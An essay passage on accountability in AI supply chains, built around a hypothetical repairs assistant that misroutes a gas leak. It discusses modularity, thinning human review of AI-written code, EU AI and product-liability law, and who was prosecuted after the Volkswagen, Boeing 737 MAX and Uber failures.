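Suppose a housing association lets tenants report repairs through a chat assistant, which marks each report as an emergency or routine and books a visit. A firm that fine-tunes general AI models for one trade wrote an instruction sheet that put gas leaks under emergencies and bad smells under drains. A labelling company abroad paid workers to sort 60,000 old repair messages according to that sheet. The fine-tuning firm used the sorted messages to fine-tune a language model it rents from the large developer that built it. An integrator then connected the fine-tuned model to the association's repairs calendar. Because the association had complained about the cost of night call-outs, the integrator added a hidden instruction to send an emergency engineer only when the tenant reports danger.

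One evening a tenant writes that her kitchen smells of rotten eggs again. Gas companies add that smell so people notice leaks, but she doesn't know this. The assistant books a drain inspection for Thursday. On Wednesday she lights the stove, and the gas ignites and burns her hands.

| Party | What it can see | What it can control | What its contract disclaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling company | The old messages and the instruction sheet | How its workers sort messages | Every later use of the labels |
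| Base-model developer | Its own training data and tests, and some of the traffic from customers | The model, its updates and who may use it | The accuracy of answers and whatever customers do with them |
| Fine-tuning firm | The labels and its own test results | The instruction sheet and the further training | Faults in the base model, and results in settings it has not tested |
| Integrator | Its hidden instruction and the chats from a short trial | The instruction, the chat window and the link to the calendar | Faults in either firm's model |
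| Housing association | Reports, bookings and complaints | Whether staff check the routine bookings | Emergencies, which a notice tells tenants to report by telephone |
| Tenant | The chat window | Whether to telephone instead | Nothing, since she negotiated none of these contracts |

The sheet alone might have done no harm, because in the fine-tuning firm's tests the assistant usually asked a follow-up question when someone mentioned a strange smell. The integrator, who never saw the sheet, discouraged those questions in an instruction that the firm never saw.

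*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) gives three reasons why an organisation that uses AI may not know about risks its suppliers created. The suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons. They may not realise they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from how the parts work together and appear only in use, as it did in the tenant's kitchen.

Hidden instructions make such combinations hard to trace. *Position is Power* (2025) examines system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a language model before any user types. Each organisation in the chain can add its own instructions but can't see the others', even though any of these instructions may significantly change the model's behaviour.

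Companies also use contracts to distance themselves from the people at the start of the chain. On the website of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the researcher David Widder recalls that OpenAI denied responsibility for the low pay and poor conditions of workers who filtered traumatic content for ChatGPT, because it had given the work to a subcontractor. Nike at first answered complaints about sweatshops in the same way.

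### The accountability horizon

Cobbe, Veale and Singh use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a party cannot see along its own supply chain. A company generally knows which companies it deals with directly, and perhaps which ones those companies deal with, but little beyond that. The chain can also change between one use and the next. A camera system might use one service to detect faces and send a picture to a second company's face-recognition service only when the first finds a face, so the full list of participants may be clear only afterwards.

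This undermines risk assessment, a popular tool in AI policy. To assess the repairs assistant properly, somebody would have to know both how the developer and the fine-tuning firm trained the model and how tenants describe gas leaks. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often no party has enough knowledge or control of both production and use to do this reliably.

Some parties in the chain have more control than others. A customer may depend on a large provider for its whole product, but the provider depends very little on any one customer, so it can offer its terms as take-it-or-leave-it. Cobbe and colleagues describe service agreements in which providers disclaim legal accountability for what happens through their services but reserve the right to change or withdraw those services at will.

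Such agreements continue what Nissenbaum called ownership without liability. The same disclaimer is harder to justify for a company that runs a model on its own servers than for one that sold a program on a disk. The seller gave up most of its control over that copy, whereas the company running the model can correct it overnight or cut off a customer who misuses it. Cobbe and colleagues saw these chains consolidating around Amazon, Microsoft and Google, so that a fault in one provider's service could spread to many applications. One correction there could also protect more people than anything the customers could do separately.

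*No One to Blame* (2026) goes further and describes nine conditions under which accountability for AI cannot be achieved, including the spread of work across organisations. That claim seems too strong for the repairs assistant. The fine-tuning firm still has its sheet and the integrator its instruction, so an investigator who could demand both, and rerun the tenant's message with and without the instruction, would have a good explanation fairly soon. But no contract in the chain gives anyone the right to ask for both documents, and nobody had a reason to compare them before the accident.

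### Why modularity hides things

Some of this ignorance is deliberate. Modularity is the practice of building parts that people can use without knowing how they work inside. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas called the principle behind it information hiding. Each part, or module, has an interface that specifies the requests it accepts and the replies it gives, and other programmers need to know nothing else about it. The integrator's program sends a tenant's message and receives the word "routine". The developer can rewrite everything behind the interface without requiring the integrator to change a line of code.

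Hardly anyone could build complex software without modularity, which lets specialists work separately and keeps one repair from making others necessary elsewhere. Widder and Nafus (2022) note in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain* that the evidence for its benefits is mixed. Modular software may need fewer repairs, but a program with too many small modules can suffer from errors at the interfaces. The locked stairwell door in the office-block fire was also an interface error.

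The interface that lets people use a software module without seeing how it works also keeps the module's maker from seeing who uses it. The maker of a sorting program does not learn whether it sorts holiday photographs or reports of gas leaks. Good technical practice is to design the program so that it does not depend on this information, but a programmer would need the information to foresee harm.

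Language models make this worse because their interfaces specify so little of their behavior. A door controller's specification can state what it will do with each kind of message. A language model's interface fixes the format of requests and replies, but nobody can list how the model will handle every sentence a tenant might write. The integrator cannot look inside the module and has no full specification to rely on instead.

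### Twenty-seven developers

Widder and Nafus interviewed 27 AI practitioners to learn how people who work in such chains think about their own responsibility. The participants worked in North America, Asia, Europe and Africa, and included employees of eight companies, four university researchers and seven contributors to open-source projects. Widder and Nafus recruited them through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid services and referrals. Most interviews lasted about an hour. The two then looked for common themes in the transcripts and discussed them weekly.

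Most participants readily agreed that AI could do harm, but they thought preventing it was somebody else's job, almost always outside their own team. They believed that control over the effects grew as a system got closer to a particular use, so those who made general tools thought they could do the least. One said "I didn't make the gun," comparing himself to a manufacturer of pipe-making equipment whose customer's pipes end up as gun barrels.

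A developer in the middle of the chain had built a machine translation demonstration from existing parts. He did not take full responsibility for the framework he used, because it came from an open-source project, and he thought final responsibility lay with whichever client deployed the service. He was sure that any engineer in the field would know about bias.

Widder and Nafus's participants passed responsibility down the supply chain because they thought control lay closer to users. But everywhere the researchers looked in the chain, even near users, responsibility seemed to belong somewhere else. A technical lead who built virtual-reality services for defence clients, for example, was glad that programme managers stood between him and the customers, because he could "turn a blind eye to certain social aspects". He also worried about depending on Facebook's headsets, because he did not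 trust the company.

The way work was organised encouraged this. One participant had no time in his week for responsible AI because nobody above him had asked for it. Teams gave ethics forms to contractors or to whoever did the administrative chores. A user-experience researcher knew all his current clients but expected to lose track of them once his company reached the 10,000 it hoped for.

Some participants did act on what they knew. One team removed tools that would have made it easy to turn a face-detection program into one that identifies people. Others could still build such a program, but with more work. One woman watched a client's videos of garment workers on fifteen-hour shifts and realised that the "object tracking" her team was to build would record their rest as idleness. Her team gave the project a low priority until the client went away.

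The sample cannot show how common any of these attitudes is. Only one of the 27 identified as a woman, and people who agree to an interview about ethics may think about it more than their colleagues do. The interviews also show only how much power developers believed they had, and they may have had more. For example, the team that removed the face-recognition tools was making general-purpose software, and most participants thought developers of such software could do little.

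### Located accountability

Widder and Nafus build on an idea that Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, published in 2002. Suchman objected to designing as if from nowhere, that is, as though the maker had no particular position or relationships. Nobody can see every use of a technology, but each person works with particular colleagues, suppliers and customers, and can answer to them for what is visible from that position. Suchman called this located accountability. In her view, developing a system means "entry into the networks of working relations" rather than producing a separate object.

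Under this idea, a programmer at the fine-tuning firm has to ask the integrator what it will add to the model, and tell the integrator that the tests did not cover instructions about emergencies. She does not have to imagine everything that could go wrong in 9,000 flats.

Widder and Nafus suggest three ways to apply this, which differ in how much modularity a company gives up. It can keep its modules and let each team add what it knows to a *model card*, a document about a model's limits that is distributed with the model. It can strengthen the connections between companies, for example by having customers ask how a supplier obtained its data and paid its labellers. Or it can reject modularity and build for one group of people at a time. Their example of this last approach is a patient intake form for community health workers in North Carolina, which took the researcher Mary Gray and her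 collaborators 19 months of weekly meetings and another six months of biweekly meetings.

The second option fits the repairs assistant best. A contract requiring the integrator to rerun the fine-tuning firm's tests after adding its own instruction would probably have revealed the missing follow-up question. A landlord can't spend two years on a booking form, and a model card would have helped only if somebody had thought to record what the sheet said about smells.

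### When AI writes the code

So far the people in the chain have at least known their own part of it, but that is becoming less certain as AI writes more of the software. In October 2026 Anthropic published its S-1, the filing in which a US company describes itself before selling shares to the public. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports from the filing that Claude, the company's AI model, now writes 90 per cent of its own code. That figure doesn't show who decided what the code should do.

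Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the main program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this review at a mid-sized software company, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to help double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached this goal in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

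The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025 but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share in which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to about 21 per cent. Automated review rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. Since the number of pull requests and the share without human review both roughly tripled, about nine times as many changes went through without a human reviewer.

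He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and AI-written changes were no more likely to be followed by bug fixes than by new features. But these measures miss service failures and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. The company was also unusually well suited to AI, because it had many new projects and no limit on spending for the tools. The review bots may have been good enough for most of its changes.

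Human review has declined less uniformly in open-source projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that publish AI software. Humans reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no trace of AI. The rate was typically eight percentage points lower for changes with such a trace, but weighting the results by contributor removes the gap. Among "fleet operators", a group with much stronger signs of automation, the rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent, so these contributors already worked with less review than others before AI agents arrived. The paper proposes auditing whether people still understand the work that AI does for them.

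### What a reviewer can answer for

Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, a reviewer whose approval is necessary is fully responsible for every change she approves, however briefly she studied it, even though she can explain only the changes she understood.

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median reviewer kept commenting on about three reviews a month, while the number of approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it closely and found nothing wrong. But if the change later deletes customers' records, she may be able to say only that the tests passed and the review bot flagged nothing. The developer who submitted it may know little more, having asked an AI to write it. The reviewer could then become what Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who takes the blame for a system she hardly controls.

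Reviewers also use AI to keep up. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79 per cent of developers used it to understand changes or guide their review, and 25 per cent used it to decide which parts of a change to focus on. This can improve a review, but it also means that a reviewer's explanation may rest on an AI's description of code that an AI wrote, unless she checks the description against the code. Most of the developers did check the comments that AI tools posted on changes they were reviewing.

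A reviewer can reasonably answer for which changes she chose to examine, why she trusted the tools on the rest, and whether she told her manager when there were too many. Management was responsible for the decision to triple the volume without tripling the number of reviewers. He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for the coverage and depth of review as well as for output, decide in advance which changes may skip human review, and track the code that humans no longer examine. If somebody then asked why no one had read the code, the company could cite a specific policy and, presumably, name the person who had approved it.

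### Software that gives an account

Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, propose that software agents should take part in accountability. They adopt a common three-phase description in which one party reports on its conduct, another questions the report, and the questioner then judges the first party and may impose a sanction. In their proposal, either party could be a program.

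The repairs calendar program might ask the chat assistant why it had classified a recurring smell as routine. To answer, the assistant would need to have kept the tenant's earlier messages and the instructions in force at the time. If its answer was poor, the calendar program could require it to ask about gas in future. Cranefield and Oren also expect the prospect of sanctions to lead a rational agent to devote more resources to the goals it might have to answer for.

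That last expectation holds only if designers give the agent goals that a sanction would affect. A language model may also produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, so a log of messages and actions would be better evidence. The programs could correct the booking and prevent a repetition, but neither could pay for the tenant's treatment. Cranefield and Oren explicitly leave aside accountability within the organisations that develop and deploy AI, but those organisations would still have to answer to the tenant.

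*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* considers only the responsibility of organisations. Regulated users of AI would remain primarily responsible, but developers and integrators would share responsibility according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. In the tenant's case, this would direct attention to the fine-tuning firm and the integrator, whose two texts together caused the accident.

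### Two European laws

In 2024 the European Union adopted the AI Act, which covers what companies in the chain must do before any harm occurs, and a revised Product Liability Directive, which covers who pays for an injury.

The AI Act distinguishes a *provider*, which develops a system or model and puts it on the market under its own name, from a *deployer*, which uses a system in its work. Since August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to give companies that build on a model documentation of its capabilities and limits. Providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine these providers.

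The Act's most demanding rules for AI systems cover "high-risk" uses, which include ranking emergency calls to the fire brigade but probably not sorting a landlord's repairs. Cobbe and colleagues criticised the draft Act because a customer that put an AI service to a new high-risk use would have taken on training and testing duties that only the original developer could fulfil.

The final text keeps this transfer but softens it. If a fire brigade adopted the repairs assistant to rank emergency calls, it would legally become the provider. Article 25 obliges the original provider to cooperate and to supply information and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the integrator's terms could therefore leave the fire brigade without this help. The article also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers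 to agree in writing on what information and assistance the suppliers will give, with an exemption for most free and open-source components.

Under the Act as adopted, most of the high-risk rules were to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as emergency calls, and no later than August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The timetable may have changed, so the current consolidated text is the best source for a company's compliance date.

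The Product Liability Directive would help the tenant more. It treats software as a product, including software that runs on a provider's servers, and makes manufacturers strictly liable for injuries caused by defects. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software.

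Under the new rules, the tenant could claim against the integrator as manufacturer of the assistant, and against the maker of a component if a defect in that component made the assistant defective. Each company that is liable for her injury is liable for all of it, so she does not have to calculate their shares, which they can dispute among themselves. Disclaimers in their contracts cannot limit what they owe her. If she presents a plausible case, a court can order them to disclose evidence, which might include the instruction sheet and the hidden instruction. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely.

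The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data. It would not compensate a tenant who suffered none of these harms but always waited longest for repairs because the assistant gave low priority to reports in broken English.

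## Who is blamed after an engineering failure

The tenant with burned hands could recover her losses without proving that anybody had been careless. Criminal courts usually require more, because a prosecutor has to link a particular person or company to a particular offence. Even so, responsibility does not always disappear in large networks. Prosecutors charged at least one individual after Volkswagen's emissions fraud, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, and after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The cases differ mainly in how senior the accused were and whether the charges succeeded.

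### Volkswagen's engineers and executives

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The cars kept their nitrogen oxide emissions within the legal limit during the tests, but one model emitted up to 35 times the limit on the road. The company admitted this to US regulators in September 2015. Prosecutors in the United States and Germany have pursued the case for eleven years, whereas nobody held an official inquiry into the Therac-25 overdoses.

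James Liang, an engineer in Volkswagen's diesel department, worked on the software himself. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Engineer Sentenced for His Role in Conspiracy*, he and his colleagues began designing a new engine in about 2006 and realised they could not make it meet the stricter American emissions limits. Volkswagen then had him calibrate the software to recognise the driving pattern of the US tests. He pleaded guilty, and in August 2017 a judge in Detroit sentenced him to 40 months in prison and fined him $200,000. The Los Angeles Times' *Volkswagen engineer gets prison term and $200,000 fine in emissions-cheating case* (2017) reported that this was more than prosecutors had requested.

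The same judge sentenced Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environment and engineering office in the United States, to 84 months in prison and a $400,000 penalty. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen Senior Manager Sentenced to 84 Months in Prison*, Schmidt learned of the software only in the summer of 2015. He then met regulators twice, on management's instructions, to seek approval for more cars without revealing the software. He also admitted obstructing justice. Liang had made the larger technical contribution, but Schmidt received more than twice his sentence for a few months of lying.

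Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and agreed to pay $2.8 billion in criminal penalties and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims. CBS News' *Volkswagen will plead guilty to cheating on emissions tests* also names some of the German managers whom US prosecutors indicted at the time. Most of them stayed in Germany, beyond the reach of American courts. In its plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, Volkswagen promised to identify witnesses, do its best to make employees available for interviews, and never publicly contradict its admission. The last promise does not cover employees who are defending themselves, so a manager on trial may still deny what the company has admitted.

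German prosecutors fined Volkswagen €1 billion in 2018. Only €5 million of this was a penalty, the most German law allowed, and the rest was to recover what the company had gained. Volkswagen (2018) said that by accepting the fine it admitted its responsibility.

The first Volkswagen fraud trial in Braunschweig, Germany, ended in May 2025, after nearly four years. Claims Journal (2025) names three of the four men convicted. Jens Hadler, who had led diesel-engine development, received four and a half years in prison, and Hanno Jelden, a former head of drive electronics, received two years and seven months. Heinz-Jakob Neusser, who had sat on the Volkswagen brand's board, was the most senior of the four and received the lightest sentence, a suspended term of one year and three months. Connor (2025) reported in *4 ex-VW managers guilty of fraud over diesel test scandal* that prosecutors had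 asked for prison terms of two to four years, with a suspended sentence for only one defendant.

The fourth man, a former department head, received a suspended sentence of one year and ten months. He had been the first Volkswagen employee to admit the fraud to US authorities, according to *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025), a report by the news agency dpa-AFX.

All four defendants described themselves as scapegoats. The presiding judge, Christian Schütz, partly agreed with them about the facts. He said that a great many people had divided the work of developing the engines within a very hierarchical system, and that some people with key roles had never faced charges, but he did not think this excused the defendants. The court held each of them guilty of fraud from the time he knew about the software, although it did not hold them equally responsible for the damage of about €2.1 billion. Schütz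 thought the division of labour meant that more people should have been on trial, and said his chamber would probably not have dropped some of the cases that had ended in a payment.

Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's chief executive until the scandal broke, has never received a verdict. US prosecutors charged him in 2018. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former CEO of Volkswagen AG Charged with Conspiracy and Wire Fraud* alleges that a memo warned him in May 2014 that the authorities might look for test-recognition software, and that he agreed to continue the deception after engineers explained it to him at a meeting on 27 July 2015. Winterkorn denies responsibility. A German court began trying him in September 2024 but soon stopped because of his health, and it has now provisionally dropped the case because he is unfit for trial. Fortune (2025) described Rupert Stadler, the former head of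 Volkswagen's subsidiary Audi, as the highest-ranking person convicted so far. He admitted fraud by negligence in 2023 and received a fine and a suspended sentence.

The four men convicted in 2025 have appealed, and as of November 2026 no decision was in sight, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Prozess zum VW-Dieselskandal verzögert*. A fourth Braunschweig trial was planned for eleven defendants but now has three, because prosecutors dropped the other eight cases in return for payments. The charges include failing to step in as colleagues developed the software further. The fifth and probably last trial, of seven former managers and employees, opened on 24 November, as Ludwigsburger Kreiszeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen* (2026) reported. The court has scheduled hearings in both trials until the end of 2028.

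### Boeing and the technical pilot

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a faulty sensor indicated that the plane was close to stalling, and a program called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down.

Several groups with different information made decisions about MCAS. Boeing's engineers first designed it for rare manoeuvres at high speed. In 2016 they extended it to low speeds, let it move the tail's stabiliser about four times as far, and allowed a single sensor to trigger it. Boeing employees authorised to act for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did much of the certification work. A separate FAA group decided how much training pilots would need, and depended on Boeing's technical pilots for information about the aircraft. Boeing's sales staff had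 a strong interest in that decision because the company had promised Southwest Airlines a $1 million discount per plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training.

An investigation published in 2020 by the transport committee of the US House of Representatives found that a Boeing test pilot and an engineer authorised to act for the FAA had noticed the danger of MCAS years before the first crash. In 2012 the pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the program in a simulator, and judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 the engineer asked whether the failure of one sensor could set the program off.

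Prosecutors charged only one person, Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX, who had dealt with the FAA's training group. After a simulator session in November 2016, he wrote to a colleague that MCAS now operated at low speed and that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". Prosecutors argued that he then concealed the change, which led the FAA to leave MCAS out of its training requirements and the airlines to leave it out of their manuals. His lawyers replied that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the change and that he was a scapegoat. A Texas jury acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours.

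Forkner could not have added a second sensor. He was tried for hiding a dangerous design, and the jury acquitted him. Nobody has stood trial for approving the design. Approving it may not have been a crime, because engineers can make a terrible judgement without intending to deceive anyone.

Boeing had settled its own case in January 2021 through a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors suspend a charge while a company meets certain conditions. It agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines. The agreement blamed two technical pilots for deceiving the FAA and cleared senior management of helping them. A jury later acquitted one of the pilots and prosecutors never charged the other, so no individual has been convicted of the fraud that Boeing admitted.

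In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and the Justice Department later decided that Boeing had broken the settlement. Boeing agreed to plead guilty, but in December 2024 Judge Reed O'Connor, who had once said its offence might be "the deadliest corporate crime in U.S. history", rejected the plea deal. The government then negotiated a new agreement worth about $1.1 billion and asked him to dismiss the charge. He did so in November 2025 but said he doubted that dismissal was in the public interest. Relatives of the dead asked an appeals court to revive the case.

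Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive at the time of the 737 MAX crashes, lost his job in December 2019 and left with pay and shares worth about $62 million. In 2022 he paid $1 million, and Boeing $200 million, to settle charges by the US financial regulator that after the crashes they had misled investors about the plane's safety. Neither admitted wrongdoing.

### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel. Her job was to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake.

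The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not punish anyone, published its findings in 2019. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the collision. The software classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle, and changed its prediction of her path each time. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing the road away from a marked crossing. When the software recognised an emergency, it waited one second before acting, a delay Uber had added to prevent needless braking. Vasquez heard a warning 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, so that it would not interfere with Uber's own system.

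Vasquez had spent about a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB concluded that she was watching her phone and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down. Her lawyers said that she was only listening to a television programme and was reading work messages on another device.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause of the crash of Uber's self-driving car. It listed the company's poor risk assessment and poor supervision as contributing causes, and attributed both to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety manager. It had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one a few months before the crash, and its managers rarely looked at the videos that would have shown drivers using their phones. The NTSB also criticised Arizona's weak oversight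 of testing.

Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing in the state, and the company settled with Herzberg's family within days. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. Three years later she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

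### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, named the "moral crumple zone" after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

Elish developed the idea from aviation. She and Tim Hwang studied the history of the autopilot in 2015 and found that people still held the pilot responsible as machines took over more of the flying. Her main aviation example, in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), is Air France flight 447, which fell into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the tubes that measured the plane's speed, so the autopilot switched off and the flight controls changed to a mode without their usual protection against stalling. One of the pilots kept pulling the nose up until the plane stalled, and the crew never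 recovered. Elish accepts that the pilots made mistakes. But years of automated flying had given them little practice in handling the plane at high altitude, and they had to take over in especially difficult conditions. She argues that public accounts concentrated on the pilots and paid less attention to how automation had helped put them in that position. Her other main case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators thought a valve was closed because a light on their panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent.

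Much of this applies to Vasquez, who was the person nearest to the system and the only one charged. Psychologists have known since Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s that people who watch for rare events begin to miss more of them within about half an hour. Uber gave her this kind of work, took away the colleague who might have noticed her looking down, and did little to check on her.

Unlike the Air France pilots, who were trying to fly the plane but did not understand what it was doing, Vasquez had a working brake and was looking elsewhere. Her control was limited by how long a person can stay alert, but she made little use of the control she had, and it is fair to call her negligent. The crumple zone lies in how differently she and Uber were treated, since Uber had more ways to prevent the crash than she did. Afterward, the company put a second person back in each car, removed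 the one-second delay and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on.

### Control that exists on paper

Recent writers argue that organisations are creating more jobs like hers. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, examines people who supervise swarms of drones in disaster response. The swarm's software filters and ranks information before the operator sees it. Legal duties appear as prompts for the operator to confirm, often under time pressure. Longo worries that operators may keep formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to interrupt the system or question its interpretation. Unless an organisation specifies who is responsible for what, blame tends to fall on the person working most closely with the machine.

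Longo reviewed existing literature and did not test operators, so his work explains how the problem could arise but not how often it does. Ben Green had reached a similar conclusion about government algorithms in 2022. He examined 41 policies that require human oversight and found that people generally cannot do what is required of them. He also warned that such policies can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable, because officials can point to the human who is supposed to catch its errors.

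A company can check before an accident whether its operators have useful control. It can measure how long they have to respond to realistic faults and count how often they have successfully overruled the system. An operator who has 0.2 seconds to respond has no useful control in that situation, whatever her formal duties. Longo adds that overseers have meaningful control only if they can understand and contest what the system does. In Vasquez's case, such a test would have shown that the audible warning was useless and that safety depended entirely on her watching the road.

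### Knowledge, authority and punishment

| Party | Knowledge | Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, Volkswagen engineer | Knew that the software cheated | Calibrated it; did not run the engine programme | 40 months in prison and a fine |
| Schmidt, Volkswagen manager | Knew from summer 2015 | Spoke to US regulators for the company | 84 months in prison and a penalty |
| Hadler, head of diesel development | Knew, according to the court | Led the department | Four and a half years in prison, under appeal |
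| Winterkorn, Volkswagen chief executive | Disputed | Could have ordered disclosure | Charged in two countries, no verdict |
| Volkswagen | Admitted the fraud | Controlled design, sales and dealings with regulators | Convicted in the US; fined in Germany |
| Forkner, Boeing technical pilot | Learned in 2016 that MCAS worked at low speed | Informed the FAA about training; did not control the design | Acquitted |
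| Boeing's design engineers and their managers | Some had seen the danger of an unwanted activation | Could have required a second sensor | No charges |
| Boeing | Admitted that two pilots deceived the FAA | Controlled design and much of certification | Large payments; criminal charge dismissed |
| Vasquez, Uber test driver | Knew she was not watching the road | Could brake and steer | Three years' probation |
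| Uber | Had videos of its drivers but rarely checked them | Controlled the software, staffing and supervision | Settlement and suspension of testing; no criminal charge |

Courts identified people at Volkswagen who had known about the fraud and taken part in it, even though the company had thousands of employees and a complicated hierarchy, so responsibility does not always disappear in a network. The most junior person does not always take the blame either. Schmidt's sentence was longer than Liang's, and Hadler's was the longest of the four in Braunschweig.

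These three cases cannot show how often either outcome occurs. All three are famous, partly because investigators uncovered so much, and a failure that nobody traced to its source would probably not be on such a list. The cases also involve different kinds of wrongdoing. Volkswagen's employees deliberately deceived regulators, the MAX case involved a bad design and an alleged deception, and Vasquez was careless. Company culture could explain the different outcomes, but so could national law or the quality of the evidence.

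The evidence probably explains much of why these people were charged. Liang and Schmidt had made false statements or helped others make them, Forkner had written an incriminating message, and a camera had filmed Vasquez. A manager's decision to cut a crew from two to one also leaves a record, but it looks like ordinary budgeting, and a prosecutor would have to prove that it was criminally reckless. Criminal law is better suited to a lie or a glance at a phone than to a series of poor decisions, even when the decisions do more to cause the harm.

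### Why punish individuals as well

In a 2015 memorandum, Sally Yates, then the US deputy attorney general, told prosecutors to look for responsible individuals from the start of any corporate investigation, because the Justice Department did not think it was enough to fine the organisation. She issued the memorandum nine days before regulators announced Volkswagen's violations.

The main argument for prison is deterrence. A fine is paid with shareholders' money, including that of many who bought their shares after the offence, while the managers who planned the offence may have left with their bonuses. A prison sentence punishes the person who made the decision. Daniel Lemisch, the prosecutor in Liang's case, hoped the sentence would make engineers and executives "think twice before knowingly breaking United States laws" for an employer. The threat of prison could also help an engineer who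 wants to refuse to take part, because a manager has to take "I could go to prison for this" seriously.

It would also be unfair for the law to treat everyone at Volkswagen as equally helpless, because some people refused to go along with the deception. In August 2015, one employee answered a direct question from California's regulators truthfully, against his superiors' instructions. Schmidt had met the same regulators two weeks earlier and hidden the truth.

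However, punishing individuals can hinder an investigation. Schütz complained that witnesses in Braunschweig had deliberately given false or vague testimony, some because they had been involved themselves. People who expect prosecution have good reason to keep quiet, and engineers need to hear about mistakes to correct them. This is a strong reason to reserve criminal charges for people who knowingly deceive others or consciously ignore a serious danger, and to protect those who report honest errors. Thompson wants inquiries to examine an organisation's structure separately from the guilt of its members for the same reason.

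Deterrence works poorly in a case like Vasquez's. She did not weigh the risk of prison and then decide to kill someone, and the threat of prosecution does not make watching a car drive itself less boring. Her conviction may still be justified, because Herzberg died while Vasquez neglected a duty she had accepted. But Uber had already gone back to two people per car by the end of 2018, nearly two years before prosecutors charged her.

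## The argument that engineers remain responsible

The judge in Volkswagen's first Braunschweig trial did not accept the division of labour as an excuse. Davis takes a similar view of engineers in general, in a paper whose title adapts an old vaudeville joke. A farmer with a shotgun asks who is in his henhouse, and the hobo stealing his eggs answers, "Ain't no one here but us chickens!" Davis thinks engineers answer like the hobo when they attribute what happened to "technology" or "the organisation", but he takes the reasoning seriously and replies to seven versions of it.

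### Responsibility that people take

Each version starts from a fact, such as the number of people involved or the complexity of a machine, and concludes that an engineer cannot be responsible. Davis replies that no such fact rules out responsibility, because people can take it on voluntarily. Someone who offers to water a neighbour's plants becomes responsible for them, although she had no duty before. Davis argues that engineers acquired much of their responsibility this way, either individually or through their profession.

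Davis does not treat the usual conditions for blame as strict requirements. In one of his examples, a careful, sober driver hits a cat that runs out from between parked cars. The driver could not have known the cat was there and had no time to stop. Davis thinks he should still pull over, see whether he can help the cat and perhaps call the police, because he owes something for having caused the harm. A reader who had grown up in the country told Davis that country people are much less likely to feel this way, and Davis answered that he needed only to show that the idea makes sense. Few people would blame the driver for the accident, however, so the example supports duties to explain and repair much better than it supports blame.

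### Many hands and many causes

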